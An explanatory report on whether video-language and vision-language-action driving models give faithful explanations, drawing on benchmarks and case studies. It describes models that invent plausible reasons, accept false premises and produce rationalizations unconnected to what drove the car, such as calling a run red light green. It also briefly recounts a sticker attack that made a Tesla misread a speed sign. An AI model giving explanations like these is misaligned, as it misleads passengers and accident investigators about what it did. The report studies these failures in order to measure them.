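# Can explanations of driving scenes by video-language models be trusted?

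## How video-language models explain driving scenes

A video-language model is a program that takes a sequence of video frames and a written question and produces a written answer. Researchers and companies use such models to explain driving. For example, given a dashcam clip of a car stopping at a junction and the question "Why did the car stop?", a model might answer "The car stopped because the traffic light turned red." The answer is true if the driver braked for a red light. If the light was green and the driver braked for a child at the kerb, the answer is false, but a reader who has not seen the clip will probably believe it because cars at junctions often stop for red lights. If the clip had shown an empty motorway, the same answer would be neither true nor convincing.

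People want plain-English explanations of driving scenes in large part because driving software has changed. Older systems pass information through separate components for perception, localisation, planning and control, and an engineer can trace an error to one of them. An end-to-end system maps sensor input to control commands with a single learned model. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) write in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the single model can perform better but lacks the explicit parts that made the older design explainable. A plain-English explanation seems to restore some of that explainability, and a passenger can read it without knowing anything about the software.

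### From frames to words

VideoLLaMA 2, an open model from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, has a typical design, which Cheng, Leng and colleagues (2024) describe in *VideoLLaMA 2*. The software first takes eight or sixteen evenly spaced frames, depending on the version of the model, however long the clip is. In a 40-second clip, eight frames lie about five seconds apart, so a brake light that comes on and goes out between two of them never reaches the model. The software then pads and resizes each frame to 336 × 336 pixels.

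The next component is an image encoder. In most versions it is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It divides each frame into 576 patches (a 24 × 24 grid) and outputs a vector, or list of numbers, for each patch. It processes each frame separately, so its output does not represent motion, and a car rolling to a halt can look much the same as a parked one.

Eight frames yield 8 × 576 = 4,608 vectors. A connector merges each block of two frames by two rows by two columns into one vector, which leaves 576, and maps these into the same numerical space as the language model's word vectors. This is the first step that mixes information from different moments. Cheng and colleagues chose a connector that preserves the vectors' order in space and time, because a language model depends heavily on the order of its input.

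The language model (Mistral, Mixtral or Qwen2, depending on the version) receives these visual vectors together with the question. It generates the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of an answer with the tokens w₁ to wₙ is a product:

p(w₁ … wₙ | frames, question) = ∏ₖ p(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁, frames, question)

Each new token depends on the frames, the question and the tokens already generated. Once the model has produced "because the traffic light turned", the next word is likely to be "red" almost regardless of the frames. This is due to the model's language prior, the probabilities it assigns to words based on its training and the text so far, independently of the images.

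Training does little to separate the two influences. Cheng and colleagues first trained only the connector, on about 12 million pairs of text with an image or a video. They then trained the language model as well, using captions, classification labels, and question-answer pairs. In both stages the objective was to predict the reference text, so a model that writes "because the light turned red" when the reference has those words scores the same whether it found the light in the frames or guessed. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that when a language model justifies its own answer, the justification is a run of probable tokens. Nothing in the design controls how the model gets from input to answer, so nobody can guarantee that the stated reason was the real one. This argument doesn't establish how often the stated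 reason is the real one in practice.

### Commenting on a car and driving it

The same team questioned Video-LLaMA2 about each of four clips from BDD-A, a collection of dashcam videos of busy and critical traffic. The model was a separate explainer, which means it explained the driving of a car it did not control. Such a model can be right about the car, but it has no access to the reasons for the car's actions. Its only evidence about the ego vehicle, the car that carries the cameras, is a few stills from the clip. The stills may show the traffic light, the queue ahead, or a pedestrian on the crossing. They cannot show that the driver heard a siren or had just missed a turning, or, if software drove the car, which signal in the software triggered the brake.

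Before video-language models existed, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) distinguished two kinds of explanation in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They call an explanation "introspective" if it is based on the driving system's internal state, and a "rationalization" if it justifies the behaviour after the fact. In their view, rationalizations can help people accept a self-driving car but are less useful to someone who wants to understand what causes the car's behaviour and so anticipate what it will do next.

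A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs a movement, here a driving path, often with written reasoning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model as a sequence of camera images, the car's recent motion, reasoning and a path, in which each item depends on all the items before it. The path consists of ten waypoints per second for roughly the next six seconds. Because the reasoning comes before the path, it could affect the path. One can therefore ask whether a VLA's written reasoning had any effect on where the car went, a question that would make no sense for a separate explainer.

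The answer is not obvious from the design. If "scene" stands for the images and the car's recent motion, the model computes

p(reasoning, path | scene) = p(reasoning | scene) × p(path | reasoning, scene)

and the scene appears in both factors. The model can use the images to write its reasoning and then use them again to compute the path, with the text in between as an ornament. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write down what a strict alternative would look like. The scene description would come from the images, the justification from the description, a decision such as "yield" from the justification, and the path from the decision alone. In such a model, anyone who overwrote "keep lane" with "turn right" would get a right turn, because the images would have no other way to reach the path.

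Current VLAs do not work under that restriction. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) examined AutoVLA, ORION and two Alpamayo models. In all four, the path depends on both the reasoning and the scene, although the way the reasoning affects the path differs between AutoVLA, ORION and the Alpamayo pair. They argue that when a VLA outputs "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", this implies two things: that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre, and that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing. The usual evaluations check neither, because they compare the text with a reference text and the path with a recorded drive. A model can score well on both comparisons even if its text and path are unrelated.

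One model can also fill both roles. NVIDIA's developer guide to Alpamayo 2 Super, a VLA from 2026, shows how to generate paths with reasoning and, in a separate workflow, how to ask the model questions about a driving scene. Answering written questions about an image or video is a standard task called visual question answering (VQA). *SimLingo* (2025), which presents a model that drives from camera images alone, warns that a model's answers could be inconsistent with its behaviour unless VQA is tied to its actions. A VLA that answers questions after the event may be more like a separate explainer than a driver giving its reasons.

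### Correct, plausible, grounded, consistent, faithful

An explanation is correct if its statements about the scene and the action are true. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true. In the example at the start of this section, the car braked for a child, but the explanation given was a red light. That explanation is plausible but incorrect. An explanation can also be correct but implausible. If a driver brakes hard because a plastic bag blew across the lane, a reader may find the model's accurate explanation absurd.

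An answer is visually grounded if it depends on the relevant content of the images. Suppose the light in a clip is red and the model answers "because the light is red", but it gives the same answer when someone replaces every frame with a grey rectangle. The answer is correct but not grounded, since the word "stop" in the question was enough to produce it. Now suppose a woman pushes her bicycle over the crossing and the model answers "a cyclist is riding across". If someone edits her out of the frames and the answer changes, it is grounded, even though it wrongly describes her as riding.

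Consistency is agreement among a model's answers to logically related or equivalent questions. For example, a model may answer that the light is red, that the car stopped for it, and that the car would have driven on at green. These answers are consistent with each other, but if the light was green throughout, they describe a scene that didn't happen.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer or action. A vision-language-action model (VLA) might write that it is stopping for a pedestrian who is in plain view on the crossing, when it is actually responding to the brake lights of the car in front. It would have stopped at the same spot if the crossing had been empty, so its explanation is unfaithful even though it describes the street correctly. Another VLA might mistake a life-size figure on a bus-shelter advertisement for a pedestrian, write that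 a pedestrian is stepping out, and brake for that reason. This explanation is wrong about the street, but it is more useful to an engineer who has to find the fault because it faithfully reports why the VLA braked.

Foutter and colleagues illustrate what faithfulness would require with a fallen tree that blocks the lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed, and it changes lanes. If those justifications determine the manoeuvre, the car should carry straight on once someone removes the tree from the picture. They also distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. A model might drive better because it writes out its reasoning, even if the text misdescribes how it chose the path.

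Foutter and colleagues prove that if an explanation is faithful, meaning that the model really computes its path through its written steps, then the steps must agree with the images, with one another and with the path. The converse does not hold, because a model can write consistent steps but compute the path another way, which makes the steps a rationalization after the fact. Inconsistency is therefore evidence against faithfulness, but consistency does not establish it.

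When the explainer is separate from the driving system, its explanation can only be faithful to how the explainer reached its own answer, such as "red light", not to why the car acted. The literature uses the term more loosely. In their work with Video-LLaMA2, Atakishiyev and colleagues treat an explanation as faithful if the model also answers difficult follow-up questions correctly. This tests correctness and consistency, and a model could pass by working out each answer from scratch.

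### From BDD-X to reasoning models

Written explanations of driving video go back at least to BDD-X, a dataset that Kim and colleagues published in 2018. They showed dashcam videos of human drivers to online workers who knew US driving rules, and asked them to imagine being driving instructors. The workers typed what the driver did into one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why into another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). The set covers 6,984 videos, with more than 77 hours of driving and over 26,000 actions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are often an observer's rationalizations, and that nobody could collect a controller's real reasons. The workers could also fast-forward the video, so a justification may cite something the driver had not yet seen. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises existing reasoning datasets for the same flaw. To try to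 tie the text to driving, Kim and colleagues trained a network to control acceleration and course, and made the text generator attend to the same image regions as the controller. This generally improved the explanations, but they measured improvement by how closely the text matched what the workers had written.

BDD-X nevertheless became a standard resource. *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls it pioneering and names ADAPT and DriveGPT4 among the models that used it. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language of driving explanations, still takes its material from BDD-X. A model that scores well against BDD-X has learned to write what a sensible onlooker would write. Its score is evidence that its explanations are plausible and, to the extent that the onlookers were right, correct.

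The British company Wayve brought the idea to a wider public with LINGO-1 in September 2023. Its press release, *Robot car talk*, called LINGO-1 an "open-loop driving commentator", meaning that it commented on driving without steering the car. The release also said users could ask which factors "affected its driving decisions", and Fortune (2023) wrote that the system would explain to drivers how Wayve's AI was "thinking". Like any explainer separate from the system that drives, LINGO-1 could not do this through commentary alone. LINGO-2, which followed in April 2024, was a closed-loop model that produced both the words and the driving. Automotive World's *Driving with Language* presented it as the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads.

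Many VLAs with written reasoning followed. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 171 papers on reasoning in driving models and found that growth accelerated after 2025. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer or action. They warn that a descriptive chain of thought can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. Companies, meanwhile, market the text as a way to see how the model made its decision. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). NVIDIA advertised "inspectable decisions" when it later opened the model to commercial use. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a version with 2 billion parameters for the computer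 inside the car. To save computation, this version writes out reasoning only when the situation calls for it, so routine stretches of a journey may have no written reasoning to inspect.

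## What accuracy tests show models misreading in traffic video

To explain correctly why a car braked, a model first has to identify what was on the road, how it was moving, and when the car began to slow. Researchers test this with questions that have known answers. Traffic is hard to test this way. The decisive event may last two seconds, and the object that matters may be a few pixels wide or visible only from a side camera. Explanations often depend on what another road user was about to do, and a driver may have had several good reasons to brake at once.

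### What happens between the frames

Suppose a model receives eight evenly spaced frames from a 12-second clip, about 1.5 seconds apart. A car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres from one frame to the next. In that time a pedestrian can step off the kerb and back again without appearing on the road in any frame.

Turn signals are also hard to read at this spacing. They flash once or twice a second, and recovering a regular flash takes more than two samples per flash, so the model would need more than two to four frames a second. It gets two frames every three seconds. If the lamp flashes four times in three seconds, exactly two flashes fit between consecutive frames, so every frame catches the lamp at the same point in its cycle and it looks permanently lit or permanently dark. If it looks dark, the frames contain no trace of the signal, and a model that writes "the car braked because the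 van was signalling to pull in" is guessing.

Some tests do sample video this sparsely. In *Mind the Temporal Gap*, Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026) gave VideoLLaMA 2, InternVL 3.5 and MiniCPM-V 4.5 eight frames from each ten-second clip, and gave three Qwen models about twenty. They showed the six models 1,200 simulated clips of a car and asked either-or questions, such as whether it was driving forward or backward. All six answered "forward" for all 200 reversing cars. On real footage from inside a car, they again scored 50% on this question, no better than chance. VideoLLaMA 2 recognised none of the 200 simulated cars that were slowing down, and Qwen3-VL recognised 13%. If a model mistakes a braking car for an accelerating one, it will explain something that did not happen.

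Missing frames can't fully explain the errors, since the Qwen models had more than twice as many frames and failed on reversing cars in the same way. Sreeram and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the vectors inside VideoLLaMA 2. A classifier using the image encoder's output told forward from reverse in 98.75% of new clips. One using the output of the connector, the component that feeds the language model, did so in 77.5%. Much of the evidence was inside the model but had no effect on the answer. However, the researchers did not try single or shuffled frames, so the classifiers may have picked up some detail of the simulator's images rather than motion.

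Tests on short hazards gave a similar result. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on DashBench, a set of 1,709 dashcam clips of collisions, near misses and other rare events. The clips average 7.70 seconds and the events 3.47 seconds. Each model received 16 frames per clip, about one every half second, and the researchers kept only clips in which a person could identify the event from those frames.

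OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged something unusual or dangerous in 97.83% of the clips and described the event correctly, including its cause, road users and timing, in 46.52%. The first figure means little because every clip contains such an event, so always answering "yes" would score 100%. When the prompt asked for a detailed description without hinting that anything was wrong, GPT-5 mentioned the event correctly in 31.19% of clips. The best open model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, scored 16.79% on that prompt. Models missed hazards, invented vehicles, and described collisions as near misses. Seven models specially trained on driving data did worse, and the best of them averaged 10.01% across prompts.

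Manalu and colleagues then tested whether the models made errors because they had seen too little of the event. For 823 clips in which the event filled less than half the running time, they drew all 16 frames from the event. GPT-5's share of correct explanations rose from 47.39% to 51.40%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL rose from 20.90% to 22.11%. Sparse sampling therefore causes some of the errors, but most remain without it.

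### Ordinary scenes and dangerous ones

Most driving is uneventful, so a model can do well on an average set of questions even if it can't handle the few seconds that most need explaining. *WaymoQA* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2025) separates questions about ordinary driving from questions about dangerous moments. The researchers used a list of 47 pre-crash scenarios from the US road safety regulator to find dangerous situations in recordings from eight cameras on Waymo's cars. In a 22-second recording, the dangerous part lasted two to four seconds on average. Driving experts wrote answers to some 35,000 questions, and other experts checked them. The test questions have four options, so guessing yields 25%.

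For questions about video, models saw 50 frames from a 14-second clip. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Yu and colleagues report.

| | Normal scenes | Safety-critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 96.9 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.1 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 72.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 72.7 | 49.5 |
| The same 7-billion model after fine-tuning | 76.0 | 65.0 |

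Of the two columns, only the safety-critical one includes questions about when the danger begins. Models do especially badly on these. GPT-5.2 scored 49.0% and the larger Qwen model 31.3%, against 94.0% for the experts. But models also scored lower on the safety-critical set in general scene understanding, which both sets cover. GPT-5.2 fell from 76.3% to 65.5% and the larger Qwen model from 70.6% to 46.2%, while the experts went from 100% to 97.2%. The overall gap between the sets was smaller on still images, at 11 points for GPT-5.2 instead of 17.5 on video. This is consistent with timing being part of the problem, although the image questions differ from the video questions.

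Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples of a particular task, cut the smaller Qwen model's score gap between normal and dangerous video scenes from about 23 points to 11. This used the 28,585 training questions. The model's score on when the danger begins rose from 31.3% to 58.9%. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the question format, because the training and test questions come from the same bank of 62 question types. A path-planning test by Yu and colleagues gives some evidence that the model learned more than the format. Training a model on WaymoQA alone reduced its average error over five seconds from 14.3 to 11.6, and adding WaymoQA to training on recorded paths reduced it from 4.23 to 3.81.

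Some WaymoQA questions come in pairs because avoiding one danger can create another. In one scene, the car has to cross the centre line to pass a parked motorcycle, then get back before an oncoming car arrives. When a model must answer both questions correctly to score, GPT-5.2's accuracy drops from 67.8% to 60.9% and the larger Qwen model's from 65.5% to 54.6%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy drops only from 72.8% to 70.4%. If asked why the car swerved and then swerved back, the weaker models would fairly often get one of the two reasons wrong.

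### Small objects and exact positions

Some models use such low resolution that distant objects are only a few pixels wide. A camera with a 60-degree field of view captures an area about 58 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres. If that image is scaled to VideoLLaMA 2's input width of 336 pixels, a pedestrian at that distance who is half a metre wide and 1.75 metres tall covers about 3 by 10 pixels, which is less than one of the image encoder's 14-pixel patches.

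*Box-QAymo* (Etchegaray, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the problem because it asks about one object at a time, though none of the tests here reports scores by distance. The researchers drew a red box around a vehicle or other object in Waymo footage and asked what it was, what colour it was, which way it faced or how fast it was moving. They tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and Senna, a model for driving. All three are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. Scores are given as F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of a model's answers of a given kind that are right) with recall (the share of cases of that kind that it finds).

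Qwen-VL scored 76.0 on yes-or-no questions about the whole scene, such as whether any vehicle was stationary. When asked about a single object marked by a box, it scored 42.5 on colour, 18.8 on type and 15.9 on speed. LLaVA-1.5 scored 68.8 on the yes-or-no questions, but 15.1 on colour, 6.4 on type and 12.9 on speed. Fine-tuning raised its scores to 38.5 on colour and 26.7 on type. Senna scored zero on colour and type, but only 34% of its answers were in a usable format, so its zeros may reflect poor instruction-following as much as poor visual recognition.

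Two further results cast doubt on even the better scores. When Etchegaray and colleagues left out the red box, Qwen-VL still scored 40.1 on colour, so most of its score did not depend on finding the marked object. When they added the previous frame, taken a tenth of a second earlier, Qwen-VL's score on motion questions fell from 52.9 to 50.1 and LLaVA-1.5's from 49.2 to 43.8. The annotators had also skipped objects that were hard to see, so these models would probably have more trouble with a cyclist at the far end of the street than the test suggests.

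"The car slowed because the cyclist was too close" depends on a distance, and STRIDE-QA measures how well models judge distances. Ishihara, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE-QA*, used 100 hours of driving in Tokyo, with software that worked out the position of each road user from laser scans and camera images. In the test, a model sees four front-camera frames half a second apart, with one road user marked. It has to state how far away that road user is and in what direction, both now and one, two and three seconds later. If d is the true distance and θ the true direction, the model's estimates d̂ and θ̂ count as correct when

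|d̂ − d| < 0.25 d and |θ̂ − θ| < 10°

For a cyclist 20 metres away, any answer between 15 and 25 metres meets the distance condition. OpenAI's GPT-4o met both conditions for the present moment in 18.1% of the 409 scenes. It averaged 9.6% over the four points in time and got all four right in 0.7% of scenes. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 2.4%. After fine-tuning on STRIDE-QA, Qwen scored 96.3% for the present moment but only 46.2% for one second later, and it got all four right in 28.4% of scenes. Its forecasts were worst when the road user was about to leave the camera's view, as an oncoming car does. Evidently, it is much harder to train a model to forecast where things will go than to locate them, at least with a single camera.

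Small models from 2026 have not closed this gap without such training. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tolerances to 1,000 STRIDE-QA items. Qwen3.5-9B scored 18.1%, Gemma4-E4B 13.1%, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, which also drives, 9.5%. The items came from a pool of 1,636, which equals 409 scenes at four points in time, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4o's average of 9.6% rather than its 18.1% for the present moment. On that comparison, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B, both small open models, did better than GPT-4o but still scored far below the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, at 55.0%.

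### Out of the front camera's view

A driver may stay behind a slow lorry because a car is coming up fast from behind in the next lane, which a front camera alone would not show. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces MVDriveBench, which tests such cases with 4,303 questions on short clips. Each clip shows six camera views as a grid in a single video. The researchers used a large Qwen model to choose clips for which the front view seemed insufficient. Of the 23 models they tested, the best, GPT-5.5, scored 80.1 out of 100, compared with 88.5 for people.

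Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with only the front camera. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 69.4 to 52.4, and its score on questions about which objects mattered most fell from 61.3 to 23.2, as one would expect if it had been using the other cameras. GPT-5.5 lost only 1.3 points, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.1. On questions about following objects from one camera's view into another's, GPT-5.5 scored 76.7 with six cameras and 76.5 with one, although it can't have matched objects across views when it had only one. Either the questions contain unintended clues to their answers, or GPT-5.5 is good at guessing what the other cameras would show. DriveBench tests more directly whether models can answer without seeing the scene, by degrading or removing the images.

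### What people are about to do

A model has to infer someone's intention from cues such as a drift towards the lane marking, a turned head or the angle of the front wheels, and the inference may be reasonable even if the person then does something else. On MVDriveBench's questions about intentions, people scored 77.7, their lowest result in any of the twelve categories, while GPT-5.5 scored 85.1.

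GPT-5.5's higher score does not establish that it reads intentions better than people do, because part of the score may reflect agreement among models. A model wrote the questions and the reference answers, people removed the faulty ones, and another model graded the free-text replies. In WaymoQA, by contrast, experts wrote the answers. The experts scored 96.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 73.8% on predicting what road users would do in dangerous still images.

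In *PDB-Eval*, Wu, Abdelraouf and colleagues (2025) paired video of ten drivers with video of the road and asked models to describe what each driver was doing and explain it from the traffic. They fine-tuned two open models, BLIP-2 and VTimeLLM, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-4V, which they did not fine-tune. They scored the answers with BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words an answer shares with a reference text. On explanations, BLIP-2 scored 58.55, VTimeLLM 53.89 and GPT-4V 31.35.

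These scores are little help in judging which models understood the driver. A vision-language model also wrote the reference explanations, and human filtering mainly removed irrelevant behaviours, behaviours the cameras could not show, and failed outputs. In one reference explanation, a driver's forward gaze "may correspond to watching the traffic light for changes". How closely a model matches that wording does not show whether it is right about the driver.

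A second experiment by Wu and colleagues has a more reliable standard for scoring, because predictions can be checked against what the driver did next. They combined the fine-tuned models' text with features of the video to predict the manoeuvre. When the BLIP-2 version predicted a turn, it was right 84.57% of the time, compared with 75.20% for an older method that also used signals such as speed and GPS. For lane changes, the older method was right more often, at 85.40% compared with 76.47%. As the researchers point out, drivers give more visible signs before a turn than before a lane change, so the models have more to describe.

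### Which scores are already out of date

Several of the models above are old. GPT-5.2 scores 72.6% overall on WaymoQA's video questions, compared with 64.1% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL. On MVDriveBench's questions about motion, GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 68.9, compared with 54.1 for GPT-4o and 86.7 for people. Progress there is uneven, since GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.5 at following objects across cameras.

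*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested whether four newer general-purpose models could steer a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park. The models were Grok 4.6, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. Steering around cones at low speed is a different skill from answering questions about traffic, so this result does not replace the scores above. It is a reason not to treat GPT-5's 46.52% on DashBench as the limit of what current models can do.

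### A right answer and a true reason

A model can answer a driving question correctly without having read the scene, so better scores would not fully solve the problem. On MVDriveBench, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B scored 98.6 on what the car should do but 15.6 on how other vehicles were moving relative to it. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to general expectations about driving. For example, "slow down and keep your distance" is good advice on most streets. GPT-5.5 shows a smaller mismatch. It scored 92.9 on justifying the car's behaviour, above the human score of 89.5, but trailed people by almost 18 points on motion, which many justifications depend on. The choice of questions can hide this mismatch. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a driving model from the Qwen family, argues that existing tests often ask for trivia, such as an exact count of pedestrians, or for a general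 description of the scene, and that neither requires understanding the traffic.

Answer keys also work poorly for decisions that have more than one valid reason. A car may slow before a junction while the light is amber, a bus is pulling out and the road beyond is full. Any of these could be the reason, or all of them together, but a multiple-choice question usually accepts only one. Liu and colleagues removed questions without a unique answer, and Yu and colleagues revised those with several plausible options. This makes the scoring fairer but removes the cases in which an explanation is hardest to judge. Even after the clean-up, people's justifications on MVDriveBench matched the key only 89.5% of the time.

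A laser scan can establish that a cyclist was 12 metres away, but nothing comparable can establish why the driver braked. The people who wrote the reasons in BDD-X had only the video, and so did WaymoQA's experts. For DashBench, OpenAI's o3 drafted the accounts of each event from three frames and a category label, and three people corrected them. A model that picks the expert's answer matches a careful observer's judgement, but the driver may have braked for something that neither identified.

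## Case studies that question a model's explanation

Accuracy tests compare a model's answers with an answer key and don't include follow-up questions, but a passenger who doubts an explanation can keep asking. Researchers at the University of Alberta tried this kind of follow-up questioning in three small experiments, published in 2024 and 2025, each with a different open model and four to six scenes. They picked the scenes and wrote the questions themselves, and they discuss individual answers. The experiments are therefore useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes these models make, but poor for estimating how often they make them.

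### False premises in five still images

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, showed LLaVA five scenes from BDD-A, each as a single image. LLaVA combines a CLIP image encoder with the language model Vicuna. For each scene, the researchers asked an ordinary question about what the car was doing and a false-premise question, which assumes something untrue of the scene. They call the false-premise questions "adversarial", but point out that a passenger might ask one by mistake, for example because of poor eyesight.

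In one scene, the car was driving straight on at a green light, and a sign at the junction banned right turns. The researchers asked LLaVA about a right turn. They thought a good answer would mention both the car's direction and the ban, but LLaVA answered incorrectly. It also got the other four false-premise questions wrong, although the researchers found its answers to ordinary questions about the same five images reasonable. The scenes therefore can't account for the difference. The researchers attribute the errors to the language prior, meaning that the wording of the question outweighed the picture.

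These case studies divide an explanation into four parts: the traffic scene, the action, the cause of the action, and when the user hears about it. An ordinary "why" question names the true action and leaves the model to find the cause. If the question names a false action and the model doesn't check it, the model looks for the cause of something that never happened, and on a busy street there is nearly always a plausible one.

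*PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test of false premises about images in general, includes written reasoning in which a model accepts a false premise. One question asked whether a magazine was in the upper or lower part of an image that contained no magazine. The model described an object as "a newspaper or a large magazine", then treated it as the magazine and gave its position. Another question asked for the position of a licence plate that was not there. The model considered whether nearby signs might count as a licence plate, then gave a position.

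The Alberta researchers also asked 20 people to judge LLaVA's ten answers. They judged the answers to the ordinary questions correct in 78 of 100 cases, though in two of the scenes only 12 of the 20 people did. They judged the answers to the false-premise questions wrong in 97 of 100 cases and were "not sure" in the other three. People evidently found these errors easy to spot, but the questionnaire had told them what the car was doing. A passenger who asks about a right turn because she mistakenly believes the car is turning right most needs the correction, but she doesn't have that information.

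Of the 20 participants, 17 expected incorrect answers to make them feel less safe and 14 expected to feel less comfortable. Only the figure for safety was significantly higher than the researchers' benchmark of 60%. All 20 wanted to hear an explanation before a manoeuvre rather than after it. A separate explainer is poorly suited to this because it would have to predict what the car was about to do.

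Newer models share LLaVA's weakness. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, sorted false premises into thirteen subtypes and found that vision-language models of that date still struggled to recognise them. Training on questions with false premises helped considerably, a remedy the Alberta group had already suggested for driving models. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests models in conversation. Its dialogues begin with three turns whose premises are true and then repeat a false premise, and the test scores whether the model corrects the user and still helps with the main question. The images in these tests come from everyday scenes, so the results may not carry over exactly to traffic.

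### Video-LLaVA and the light that did not turn green

In their study of safety and end-to-end driving, Atakishiyev and colleagues showed Video-LLaVA six clips of 4 to 12 seconds. The model correctly answered ordinary questions about the three real dashcam clips, from BDD-A, but failed on all three clips from SHIFT, a dataset of simulated driving.

One simulated clip had no traffic light, but Video-LLaVA's answer to a misleading question from the researchers described a red light. In another, the car was turning right, and the researchers asked, "Why is the car making a left turn?" The model's answer was that the car was turning left to avoid a collision with oncoming traffic. Where people drive on the right, a left turn takes a car across the path of oncoming traffic, so this would be a strange reason even for a real left turn. In the last clip, the car drove straight through a red light.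 When the researchers asked about this, the model's answer was that the light had turned green.

The design makes it hard to tell what caused these errors. The ordinary questions were all about real footage and the tricky ones all about simulated footage, so Video-LLaVA might have failed because of the questions or because simulated streets look different from the videos it was trained on. LLaVA's failures suggest that the questions were the cause, because the images in that experiment stayed the same. The red-light error is less clear, since the model may have misidentified the simulated light or inferred that it was green because the car was crossing the junction. Asking "What colour is the light?" on its own would have helped to separate these possibilities. Asking both kinds of question about all six clips would also have helped.

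If the model did assume a green light, the error is worrying. Most cars that cross a junction do have a green light, so this assumption usually produces a correct explanation. It fails when a car breaks the rules, which is when somebody is most likely to want an explanation. One clip can't establish that Video-LLaVA tends to make this assumption. But the six models that described every reversing car in a simulated test as moving forward made a similar mistake, since cars usually do move forward.

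### When the car is wrong as well

Atakishiyev and colleagues use the clips to distinguish four cases, based on whether the car's action and the explanation are each correct. The table lists their examples and what they think each case means for safety.

| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct action** | This is the aim. People in the car can understand what it is doing and why. *Example: the three real clips.* | People may lose trust in the explanations and even in sound driving. *Example: the invented reason for a left turn.* |
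| **Incorrect action** | The explanation can reveal the fault and help engineers to find it. *Example (imagined): the car should have stopped because the light was red.* | This is the worst case. The car is unsafe and the explanation hides it. *Example: the red light that the model called green.* |

None of the six clips produced a correct explanation of an incorrect action. The researchers imagine a car that runs a red light and an explainer that calls this a mistake. An engineer would learn that something had gone wrong but, if the explainer were separate from the driving software, would not learn whether the software had missed the light, misread its colour, or recognised it and driven on.

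The case in which both are wrong matters for another of their proposals, a log of actions and explanations for accident investigators. They discuss a scenario in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly and nobody sees it. If Video-LLaVA had written the log for the clip with the red light, it would have recorded a green light. An investigator would have needed the video or the car's data to discover the error.

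Another example in the same study does not fit the table. Researchers from the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the "3" of a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could have prompted someone in the car to intervene. This message would fall under the table's worst case because it is false. But it would still be useful because it would be faithful to what the car's software had read.

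The table therefore works best for separate explainers. For a vision-language-action model, an engineer would also want to know whether the explanation was faithful.

### Follow-up questions

A team led by Atakishiyev tested Video-LLaMA2 on four BDD-A clips. They first asked the model about each scene, then asked three kinds of follow-up question. A causal question is about why something happened, such as why a car stopped at a red light. A contrastive question is about why one thing happened instead of another, such as why the car stopped instead of turning right. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had been different, such as what the car would have done if the light had been green.

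These made-up examples show why a contrastive question can be harder than a plain "why". In places that allow right turns on red, "the light was red" explains why the car did not drive straight on, but not why it did not turn right. To explain that, the model has to identify another reason, such as a pedestrian crossing the side road or a sign that bans the turn.

Atakishiyev and colleagues report that Video-LLaMA2 answered the follow-ups correctly in three of the four scenes. In the remaining scene its first explanation was wrong, and it could not deal with the contrastive question that followed. From this they derive four conditions under which they would consider an explanation trustworthy:

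1. The model passes a test of causal reasoning.
2. It also answers contrastive and counterfactual questions correctly.
3. It can tell questions of fact from questions that call for a belief or an opinion, and justifies its answers accordingly.
4. It does not give a false explanation when it cannot answer.

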